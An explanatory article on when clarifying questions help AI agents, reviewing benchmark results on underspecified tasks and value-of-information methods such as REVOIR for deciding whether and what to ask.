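# The value of clarifying questions asked by AI agents at different levels of capability

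## What a clarifying question is and what an agent can gain from one

A clarifying question is an AI agent's request to its user for information or permission that it needs for a task. Suppose a manager tells an agent to prepare the first-quarter sales report for a company whose financial year begins on 1 July. The manager means July to September, but the agent assumes January to March and delivers an accurate report for the wrong months. Asking which calendar to use would have prevented the mistake, and the manager could have answered in a few seconds.

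Agents do mix up periods in this way. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents from three developers 500 questions about company accounts. They traced 29 of the 46 errors in their best setup to confusion over periods, such as looking up a calendar quarter instead of a fiscal one. Their questions named the period, though, and most of the confusion came from how the database (a product of Kim and Huang's employer) labelled its years. Better documentation would have fixed that, but no document records what the manager had in mind.

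Systems were asking users clarifying questions before language-model agents existed. *Asking Clarifying Questions Based on Negative Feedback in Conversational Search* (2021) recounts that search systems could ask searchers clarifying questions in a 2004 track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. By the time of the ClariQ challenge, described in *ConvAI3* (2020), researchers were working on when a dialogue system should ask and how to word the question. The newest work concerns agents whose tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, where an interruption is more disruptive than in a chat and a wrong guess can spoil hours of work.

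### Agents, harnesses and the channel to the user

An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs and searching the web. The model only produces text, and software called the harness turns that text into actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the harness's parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails.

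The harness also determines whether the agent can ask questions while it works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model asks by calling a tool named AskUserQuestion, much as it would call a tool to read a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call contains one to four questions with two to four suggested answers each, and the run stops until the user replies. It also stops when the agent requests permission, for instance to delete files. If a developer restricts the agent to a list of tools that omits AskUserQuestion, the agent cannot ask questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) recounts that the tool was the team's third attempt. The team first attached questions to the agent's plan, which confused the model, and then prescribed a text format for questions, which the model did not follow reliably.

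Other coding products have comparable features. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) mention the interactive modes of Codex and Cursor, but complain that agents seldom use any of these mechanisms at the right moment. So when an agent doesn't ask a question, the cause may be the model or the software around it.

### Missing information and double meanings

An agent has reason to ask a clarifying question when a task is underspecified or ambiguous. An underspecified task omits something needed for the result the user wants, as when someone says "book a reasonable flight" and gives no budget. An ambiguous task allows several reasonable readings. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's operating income for 2023, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. The company's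 filing supports both figures.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish ambiguous requests from underspecified ones by what happens if nobody asks. An agent can still give a complete answer to an ambiguous request, though it may answer the wrong reading. An underspecified request, in their strict sense, cannot be solved without the missing fact. In practice, a request can fit both descriptions. For example, "first quarter" has two readings, but one could also say that the manager left out which calendar to use. Trinh and colleagues group both kinds, along with contradictory instructions, as blockers, meaning details without which an agent cannot complete the task correctly.

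The distinction matters mainly because it affects how often a guess is right. An agent choosing between two equally likely calendars will be right half the time, while one guessing an unstated budget will almost never be right. Trinh and colleagues include only blockers whose answers an agent can neither look up nor plausibly guess, so nearly all success in their tasks depends on asking. Asking can improve results much less in a test built from two-way ambiguities.

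An agent can also respond honestly to missing information by making an assumption and stating it. Under the grading rules of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, an agent may assume a calendar year when the instructions name no fiscal calendar, as long as it says so. This approach suits a spreadsheet that someone will review much better than it suits making a payment or deleting a file.

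### From noticing a gap to using the answer

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) splits clarification into three problems: when to ask, what to ask, and how to respond to the answer. Later results show that a model can recognise that information is missing and still carry on without asking, so it is useful to divide the first problem in two. The agent then has four steps: notice what is missing, decide to ask about it, ask for the right thing, and use the answer correctly in the rest of the task.

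In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They tested ten models on 1,000 trivia-style questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of them. When the same models had to answer the questions, even those that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of the apparent recognition was a tendency to say "yes", and because the prompt in the second condition called for an answer. The models are also old by now, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

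Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, behaved much the same. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two human annotators judged that at least 96 percent of a sample of vague queries called for a question, but the model asked one on about 2 percent when it wasn't prompted to ask. The annotators could see the complete version of each query, which made the missing information easy to spot. The two figures therefore don't measure quite the same task, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 90 points.

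Asking is not always right. Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and users lose trust in an agent that asks too much.

How much an agent learns also depends on what it asks. "Is there anything else I should know?" would probably not have led the manager to say "fiscal". *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents with shortened bug reports and a source of answers. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions so general that the replies contained little information, while DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a user would often not know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about what it could not tell them. With about four questions per task, they learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Asking more questions does not make up for asking bad ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports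 that performance on software tasks often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows, because irrelevant or unusable replies clutter the model's context.

The last step, using the answer, is easy to overlook because a good question looks like success. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 20.2 percent on ambiguous financial questions when it could ask for clarification, against 95.4 percent when they supplied the intended reading. Models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in turning a clarified intention into a correct answer. That conclusion may be too strong, because their agents could ask only yes-or-no questions and the median item had four plausible readings, so one well-aimed question could leave several of them open. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Do LLMs Know What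 to Ask and When?*, where models that received the same completed exchange of questions and answers still differed in whether they answered correctly. As an example of such a failure, Qwen 3 Coder, in tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, got the location of the faulty files from the user and then searched the code for them anyway.

An agent gains from a question only if it succeeds at all four steps, so moderate weaknesses compound quickly. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, given success at the earlier ones, completes all four only 41 percent of the time.

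### Measuring the gain

Ordinary tests of agents cannot show any of this, because their makers try to leave nothing to ask. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, which is sound advice for measuring how well an agent carries out a task. To measure the value of questions, researchers instead take a complete task, remove some of its details or make them vague, and run the agent under three conditions.

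The no-question baseline is the agent's success rate on the incomplete task when it cannot ask questions. The second figure is its success rate on the same task when it can ask. The full-information ceiling is its success rate when it has everything it needs from the start. Suppose an agent scores 40, 60 and 90 percent. Its gain from asking is the second figure minus the first, or 20 percentage points. Missing information lowered its success rate by 50 points, and asking questions recovered two fifths of that loss.

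Without the baseline, an evaluation can credit an agent's questions for answers it would have guessed correctly anyway. In an example Huang and colleagues give from MediQ, an interactive medical test, a mid-sized model answers roughly 60 to 70 percent of cases correctly from the incomplete description alone. The ceiling is needed to tell whether an agent that failed after asking had asked badly or could not do the task.

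Names for the three conditions vary, and one word changes sides:

| Study | No-question baseline | With questions | Full-information ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Hidden | Interaction | Full |
| Trinh and colleagues | Baseline | With tool | Full information |
| Pu and colleagues | Score on the underspecified task | Score with user tool | Baseline |

Studies also differ in how they calculate the gain. The invented agent's 20-point gain is a 50 percent improvement on its baseline, and its final score is 67 percent of its ceiling. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use both measures, reporting improvements of up to 74 percent over the condition without questions and, for Claude Sonnet 4, a result at 89 percent of full performance. The second measure makes questions look more useful than they are, because the invented agent would reach 44 percent of its ceiling without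 asking anything. Percentage points are safer for comparing studies, and dividing them by the number of questions gives the gain per question.

Several of the agent studies score by pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. This reduces the effect of bad luck, but it also rewards guessing. An agent that guesses at random between fiscal and calendar quarters has a 50 percent chance of being right on a single attempt and an 87.5 percent chance of being right at least once in three. If asking always led to the right report, it would add 50 percentage points to the single-attempt score, which is the relevant one for a manager who receives one report, but only 12.5 points to pass@3.

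### The simulated user

Studies need consistent answers to thousands of agent questions, so most use a simulated user, a language model that holds the missing information and replies on the user's behalf. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives this model short instructions, which say that it knows what it meant by its original question, should answer in one sentence from the background supplied, and should dismiss any question the background cannot answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and say it didn't know when a detail was missing from the original bug report. Trinh and colleagues allow the simulated user even less freedom. It only judges whether a question matches a registered blocker, and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question".

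These arrangements make a test repeatable and let a researcher know exactly what the agent could have learned. They also provide an unusually good respondent, who replies at once and never tires of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that their respondent may be more cooperative than real people. It also knew which files needed changing, which was not in the bug report given to agents in the full-information condition. Performance in that condition is therefore not a strict upper limit on what asking could achieve.

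### Why greater capability could raise or lower the gain

A stronger model should make better use of an answer. Learning which quarter the manager meant helps an agent only if it can do the rest of the task. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues where models could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-information performance and Llama 3.1 70B only 54 percent. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4 had up to 100 turns and Llama had 30. Coding skill also did not fully explain the results, since the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 came about as close to its own full-information performance as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did.

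A stronger model also needs fewer answers. When Sonnet 4 could not ask questions, it searched the code at length and tried several solutions to make up for the missing detail. This improves the result an agent can get without asking, so a question adds less. In the example of the manager's report, however, a capable agent can learn from public filings that the company's year starts in July, and may infer that a manager there probably thinks in fiscal quarters, but it cannot look up what this manager meant.

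Both effects can operate at once, and the measures then diverge. Suppose a successor to the invented agent scores 70 percent without questions, 88 with them and 95 with full information. Asking adds slightly less to its success than before, 18 points instead of 20, but the successor is much better at getting what it needs from the user, recovering 72 percent of the missing value instead of 40. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats the value of a question as the improvement that its answer makes possible, an idea that decision theorists formalised as the value of information. On that view, the 18-point gain is the figure that counts when the agent decides whether to interrupt.

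## How decision theory values a question

An agent should ask a question if the expected benefit of having the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, showed how to calculate this benefit in a 1966 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). His example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The company thinks the cost could be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say) and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. If it learns nothing more, its best bid is 1.25, which brings an expected profit of 27/96.

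Howard then supposes that a clairvoyant offers to reveal one of these numbers. If the company knew its own cost, it could adjust its bid, and its expected profit would rise to 28/96. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that, or stay out when the rival's price was too low, and its expected profit would rise to 54/96. So the company should pay at most 1/96 to learn its own cost, but up to 27/96 to learn the rival bid. The rival bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether it gets the contract. These amounts are upper limits on what any real investigation of the same numbers is worth, since no investigation can reveal more than the clairvoyant would.

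### What makes an answer valuable

For an AI agent, the user plays the clairvoyant's part. The value of information is

*expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now*

and the agent should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. Since the agent must decide before it hears the answer, the first term is an average. For each answer the user might give, the agent works out the best action and its expected result, and then weights those results by how likely each answer is.

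An answer that would not change the agent's action therefore has no value. If the same action is best whatever the user says, the agent's expected result, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as if it had not asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves this in its appendix. The appendix also shows that the value of information is never negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and always picks the best of a fixed set of actions, because such an agent can ignore an unhelpful answer. If questions leave an agent worse off on average, either the burden of asking outweighed the value of the answers or the agent misjudged the questions.

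Even a relevant answer is worthless if it cannot change what the agent does. Suppose the agent preparing the first-quarter report thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the manager means July to September. The manager is away, and the agent can ask only a colleague who is right about such things 65 percent of the time. If the colleague says "January to March", the chance of July to September falls to 56 percent. That is still the more likely meaning, so the agent will prepare the same report whatever the colleague says. A colleague who is right 80 percent of the time would be worth asking, because that answer could change which report the agent prepares. Howard noted that his theory also covers clairvoyants who are imperfect through "incompetence or mendacity", and the same reasoning applies to users who misremember or answer carelessly.

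A request for permission can be valuable even when the answer is predictable. An agent may be almost certain that the manager will let it delete last year's drafts, so the reply will hardly change its beliefs. But *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, sets out a framework in which an agent may not act on the outside world without verified authorisation, however large the expected benefit. Under that rule, a "yes" is valuable because it allows the agent to take an action it otherwise couldn't. The survey adds that a question can also immediately affect the relationship with the user, for instance as a courtesy, even if the answer has no informational value.

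### Why bits are not enough

Many systems choose questions by a different measure, expected information gain, which is the agent's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possibilities, where *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and sixteen have four bits. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived a measure of this kind from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach decisions.

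Decision theory values a question by how much its answer can improve the agent's decisions, regardless of how much information the answer carries. Suppose an agent writing a report asks its manager which of sixteen equally likely directors will read it first. The answer provides four bits of information but doesn't change the report. Asking which of two calendars to use, when one is 70% likely to be right, provides only 0.88 bits on average but may prevent a report on the wrong months.

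Howard objected to using Shannon's theory outside communications because it ignores consequences. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, then learning of either event conveys the same amount of information. In his bidding example, the rival bid has twice the range of the company's cost, so learning the bid to the same precision provides only one more bit, but it is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost.

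Information gain works well when the task is to identify something and every mistake is equally bad. *Rational Clarification* derives it as a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to what the user meant. Outside that case, another drawback of information gain is that a user's time can't be subtracted from bits, so an agent that uses it needs an additional rule for when to stop asking.

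### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the calculation fit together. A task has two possible readings, and the agent correctly assigns probability *p* to the likelier one. A correct result is worth 10 points and a wrong one −10. The agent succeeds with reliability *e* if it reads the task correctly and always fails if it misreads it.

If the agent doesn't ask, it acts on the more likely reading and succeeds with probability *pe*, so its expected result is 10*pe* − 10(1 − *pe*), or 20*pe* − 10. With a perfect answer, it always has the right reading and succeeds with probability *e*, so its expected result is 20*e* − 10. The answer is worth the difference, 20*e*(1 − *p*).

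| Probability of the likelier reading (*p*) | Reliability (*e*) | Expected result without asking | Expected result with the answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

If asking a question deducts 2 points, the agent should ask in the first two cases but not in the third. The answer is worth less in the second case than in the first because the agent will fail half the time even if it interprets the request correctly. It is worth less in the third because the agent would probably have guessed right without asking.

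The factor *e*(1 − *p*) is the gain from asking as researchers measure it, here 30, 15 and 5 percentage points. The factor of 20 is the difference in value between success and failure. If a wrong report wastes two hours of the manager's time, even the 5-point gain in the last row saves six minutes on average, which justifies a question that takes the manager a minute to answer. If the error wasted only ten minutes, the same question would save 30 seconds on average and would not be worth asking. Two studies can therefore measure the same gain in success and still have different implications for whether an agent should ask.

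The result also depends on the agent's other options. In the second row, an agent that could decline the task for a score of 0 would do so rather than accept an expected loss of 3. With the answer, it could still expect only 0, so the question would be worth nothing to it. An agent could also prepare both reports and let the manager pick one. A question would then save only the effort of producing the extra report.

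*Rational Clarification* gives a real example of this last strategy. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. When the model had more than minimal time to reason, direct answers like this scored higher than every method that asked questions. These answers benefited from scoring that did not penalise length, but a user may well prefer a list of four actors to a question. The strategy does not suit actions such as bank transfers, where the user wants only one version carried out.

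### What the formula predicts for stronger models

A more capable model executes tasks better, which raises *e* and increases the gain from asking, but it also infers the user's intent better, which raises *p* and reduces the gain. If a model's reliability rises from 60 to 90 percent and its chance of misreading the task falls from 30 to 20 percent, the gain stays at 18 points. It grows only if reliability rises by a larger factor than misreadings fall.

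The gain can therefore peak at a middle level of capability. Suppose a weak model has *e* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, a middling one has 0.8 and 0.6, and a strong one has 0.95 and 0.9. Their gains from a perfect answer are 15, 32 and 9.5 percentage points. The weak model gains little because it often fails even with the answer, and the strong one because it can usually infer the answer without asking. Reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, so once a model is close to that limit, further improvements in inference can only reduce the value of its questions.

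The gain does not always peak, though, because *p* may stop rising. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a flight to London without mentioning a budget or preferred times, and argues that no amount of capability can resolve this without outside input. That is slightly overstated, since past bookings might offer clues. Without clues, *p* stays constant and the gain keeps rising with *e*. If the agent has almost no chance of guessing the missing fact, the gain is nearly equal to *e*. The formula therefore predicts that, as models improve, questions will lose value in tests where a clever agent can infer what the user meant, and gain value in tests built around facts that only the user knows, such as HiL-Bench.

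The formula also assumes that the agent asks the right question and uses the answer correctly. If it does both only a fraction *k* of the time and otherwise falls back on its best guess, the value becomes 20*ke*(1 − *p*). An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time at each of the four steps from noticing a gap to using the answer has a *k* of 0.41, which reduces the 6 points in the first row to about 2.5. Stronger models presumably also have a higher *k*, which would delay the peak.

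### How language models estimate the value

To apply the theory, an agent needs a list of things the user might mean, a probability for each, a prediction of how the user would answer each question, and a score for each possible outcome. None of these comes with the task, so the agent has to estimate them.

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) was an early paper to do this with neural networks. It used posts from StackExchange, a group of websites where people ask for technical help and others often reply with a clarifying question. In the paper's main example, someone needs help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is bad because the answer is unlikely to help. Asking whether the person has one particular version with one particular kernel is also bad, because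 a "no" would leave almost all the possibilities open.

For each post, Rao and Daumé's system finds the ten most similar posts and takes the questions people asked there, with their answers, as candidates. One network estimates how likely each answer is, and another estimates how useful the post would be with that answer added. For each question, the system multiplies the two estimates for every answer and adds up the products, then ranks the questions by their totals. After training on about 62,000 posts with their questions and answers, the system produced rankings that matched expert judgments better than simpler models' rankings did.

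Their formula leaves out the value of acting now. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the missing term is the same for every question, but it means the formula can't be used to decide whether to ask at all. The network was also trained to give high scores to the question and answer that really followed a post and low scores to the other nine, so its scores reflect what people ask, which is only an indirect measure of what helps them solve the problem. The experts' judgments suggest that finding the single best question may not matter much. Two experts reading the same post rarely chose the same favourite (their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other.

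Dong and colleagues use a language model for the entire calculation, including the decision to stop asking questions. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then considers a small set of questions with a limited number of answers, such as yes or no, and predicts how the user would reply to each under each possibility. For every predicted reply, it updates the probabilities and finds the best action. For each question, the agent averages the values of these actions, then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

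Dong and colleagues tested this in four settings: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight for a user whose past choices were known, and shopping online from requests with details removed. The main comparison was with an agent that keeps asking until its confidence passes a threshold, regardless of the stakes. In one pair of games, a correct animal was worth 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions about the animal, only 55 percent confident but correct, while the threshold agent asked 17. In the diagnosis game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90 percent confident but wrong, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and was correct.

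The overall results favour the value-of-information agent, but less consistently. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14 on the animal and diagnosis games combined, where the maximum works out at 20, against 11.49 for the best threshold. An agent with a fixed allowance of 20 questions per animal and ten per diagnosis scored 14.40, because the penalty was so small. When the penalty rose to 0.05, that agent dropped to 6.00 and the value-of-information agent scored 9.07. In the shopping task at the same penalty, an agent that never asked questions scored 0.54 and the value-of-information agent scored 0.52.

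The method had a more serious problem when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat its best competitor by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Dong and colleagues picked the strongest competitor after trying many settings, which made it hard to beat. Even so, an agent that valued its questions correctly should not on average do worse than one that stays silent, because it could stay silent too, so this agent must have overvalued its questions.

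*Rational Clarification* extends the approach to requests whose possible meanings nobody has listed in advance. In its question-answering test, a model generates five interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then writes five candidate questions, simulates a reply to each under every interpretation, and rates how good its final answer would be after each reply. The method, called REVOIR, also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. If corrections take little effort, acting on a guess is another way to find out what the user meant, so there is less reason to ask first.

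The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that was identical except that it maximised information gain. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to answer ambiguous questions, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. Without asking anything, the model scored 0.495. With about two questions per task, REVOIR scored 0.537 and the information-gain version 0.526. When the researchers lowered the penalty for asking, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions and scored 0.553, while the other version asked 9.1 and scored only 0.536. The information-gain version kept asking questions that reduced its uncertainty after they had stopped improving its answers. REVOIR's questions also became much less useful, with the first two adding about 0.02 each to the score and the next three or four adding less than 0.005 each.

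When the user could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and relied on 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and also needed 1.7 corrections.

REVOIR's advantage over an ordinary prompt was much smaller on Llama 3.1 8B. Told only to reason and then ask or answer, the model scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions. With REVOIR, it scored 0.5435 with about as many questions, but used more than six times as much text. Differences this small are also hard to grade reliably. When people compared pairs of answers, they considered 39 of 96 pairs equally good, and agreed with the automatic grader on 41 of the remaining 57.

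The case for explicit calculation is stronger for models that ask too few questions by default. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers were less accurate than REVOIR's with the same model. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing an answer rather than considering whether to ask.

REVOIR's largest gains came in simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. REVOIR probably beat that agent by making better use of each answer, helped by examples of other users' preferences in its prompt. Better choice of questions cannot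 easily explain the result, because the other agent had far more answers to work with.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

All of these methods rely on the model's own probabilities, and errors in them can lead to large losses. In the worked example with *e* = 1 and a penalty of 2 points per question, if the true probability of the likelier reading is 0.7 but the agent believes it is 0.95, the agent values the answer at 1 point instead of 6, doesn't ask, and misses a net gain of 4 points. An agent that believes 0.7 when the true probability is 0.95 gives up 2 points for an answer worth 1, so it loses only 1 point. Overconfidence loses more points here and is also harder to spot, because a user notices a needless question but may not notice a wrong assumption. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where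 the stakes were higher.

The problem is worse when the agent never considers a possible reading of the request. That reading then has a probability of zero, so the calculation assigns no value to a question for revealing it, and no formula for choosing questions can correct the omission.

Errors in predicting how the user will reply seem to matter less. *Rational Clarification* tested REVOIR with a simulated user that dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR did not account for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both Llama models when the first answer was final.

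The burden a question places on the user is hard to quantify. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, whether it is the first or the tenth, and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience interruptions. REVOIR penalizes only the words beyond a set limit, so a short question carries no penalty even if it comes at a terrible moment. Tang and colleagues account separately for interruptions, the effort of answering, mistaken actions and lost privacy, but someone must still decide how much weight each gets. These choices can determine which method performs best. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Gemini, the best of the simpler strategies was a high confidence threshold when the penalty per question was 0.01, and never asking when it was 0.20. The penalties in these experiments are assumptions, although researchers can measure how interruptions affect real people.

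The value of a question can also change during a task. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent that stays silent can still ask later. An agent that might find the fiscal calendar in the company's files should look there before it bothers the manager. But waiting does harm if the agent meanwhile builds on a wrong guess.

The last weakness is that the methods look only one question ahead, which REVOIR itself calls "myopic". Suppose the agent doesn't know which calendar the manager uses or which of two divisions the report should cover. Each has two equally likely answers, the report is useless unless both are right, and the agent may decline for a score of 0. Acting on a guess succeeds a quarter of the time and has an expected score of −5, so declining is better. Learning only one of the answers raises the chance of success to a half and the expected score to 0, which is no better than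 declining. Learning both is worth 10 points, but an agent that looks only one question ahead will ask neither question, because each is worth nothing alone.

The animal game has the same structure. With 100 equally likely animals, any yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 percent, so its one-step value is 0.01. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, a one-step agent with accurate probabilities would ask nothing, even though seven well-chosen questions could identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. Dong and colleagues' agent did ask questions, and in their example it valued "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26. The most likely explanation is that it greatly overestimated how much a single answer would tell it, which happened to make up for looking only one step ahead.

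An agent can look further ahead, but the number of outcomes to consider grows quickly. With five candidate questions and two answers to each, it must consider 10 outcomes for one step, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. A simpler remedy is to treat several questions as a bundle and ask them in one message, as Claude Code's question tool allows.

The average gain per question can also misstate what each answer is worth when answers are combined. In Howard's example, knowing both the company's cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 that the two are worth separately, because a company that knows both can never lose money on the contract. Dividing by two gives 14.5/96 per answer, but learning the cost adds at most 2/96 and learning the rival bid adds at least 27/96, whichever the company learns first.

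## Puzzles and games in which the best question is known

Some puzzles and games specify every possible answer to a question and what would follow from each, but real tasks rarely do. In a logic puzzle, for example, the rules determine which missing fact is needed to solve it. By working out that fact in advance and checking whether the model asks for it, a researcher can grade the question separately from what the model does with the answer.

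### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains thousands of puzzles that a model can solve once it is given at most one missing fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must calculate how many she has now. As an equation, this is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₀ is missing. The right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start. Asking how many she ate is useless because the puzzle already states that number.

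The harder puzzles have the same structure but many more facts to choose from. Each logic puzzle contains rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as that she is stubborn if she is both jittery and strange, along with a few facts about her and a question about whether she has some further property. The average puzzle involves 38 properties, and the model must pick one that would settle the question if it knew whether Alice had it. In the planning puzzles, the model looks for the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing, say, whether block D is on top of block B. It chooses its question from a list that includes asking nothing, because some of these puzzles already contain all the information needed.

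The best models picked the right question in more than 90 percent of school maths problems but in only 40 to 50 percent of the harder logic and planning puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest on logic, at 50 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored highest on planning, at 47 percent. A simple search program that followed the rules up to ten steps deep found the right question in 99.8 percent of the logic puzzles and 93.9 percent of the planning ones. The model scores date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

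Li and colleagues also tested whether models asked the wrong questions because they couldn't solve the underlying puzzles. They gave the models the missing facts, then recalculated the question scores using only the puzzles each model could solve. In planning, GPT-4o's score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 16 to 36 percent, so some of its bad questions came from puzzles it couldn't solve anyway. But most of its questions were still wrong, and the logic scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability may be necessary for asking the right question but is not always sufficient.

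The logic half of that evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could often have passed by guessing. Each completed logic puzzle has a yes-or-no answer, and a puzzle counted if the model solved just one of several completed versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed on all 1,150 puzzles, so the recalculation excluded none of them for that model.

MT-InfoSeek (Huang et al., 2026), a successor to QuestBench, provides better evidence. Qwen3.5-27B solved every completed logic puzzle it was given, but when it had to name the one fact missing from an incomplete puzzle, it was right only 47 percent of the time.

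### Several missing facts

MT-InfoSeek contains puzzles in logic, maths, gene regulation and medicine, each missing up to four facts, as well as games of Twenty Questions. Suppose, for example, that a hidden animal must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills will identify a shark. If the answer is no, the model still has to ask whether the animal lays eggs and, if it does, whether it has feathers. Huang and colleagues count this as three missing facts because a model needs up to three answers to be certain.

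The main measure, final sufficiency, is the share of runs in which a model collects enough answers to determine the solution. The model's own conclusion does not affect the measure, so a lucky guess does not count. This matters in the logic puzzles, where a guess is right half the time. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in 68 percent of runs but had collected enough information in only 41 percent.

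| Model, on logic puzzles | Named the one missing fact | One fact missing: collected enough | Questions asked | Three facts missing: collected enough | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59% | 100% | 2.1 | 96% | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 33% | 98% | 2.6 | 90% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 98% | 3.5 | 86% | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 81% | 2.1 | 71% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 95% | 1.3 | 41% | 2.8 |

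Gemini 3 Flash was the best of these models at naming a single missing fact and the worst at collecting three. It usually stopped too early, asking fewer than three questions on average. GPT-5 chose worse questions but kept asking until it had the information it needed, and with three facts missing, it continued past that point in 82 percent of runs.

A model that asks nothing scores zero on this measure, so the gain per question is the score divided by the number of questions asked. With one fact missing, Gemini 3 Flash gained 73 percentage points per question and GPT-5 gained 47. With three missing, Gemini gained 14 and GPT-5 gained 20. Which model makes better use of the user's time therefore depends on how much the user left out.

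A larger model did not necessarily do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information in only 38 percent of the logic puzzles with three missing facts, slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash. But it was far ahead in one of the gene-regulation tasks, where a model asks about the starting state of individual genes to predict how a network will settle. With four facts missing, it collected enough information in 91 percent of runs, against 63 percent for GPT-5. Huang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro under fewer conditions than the others, but a gap this wide suggests that a model's tendency to stop asking too soon can vary by subject. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

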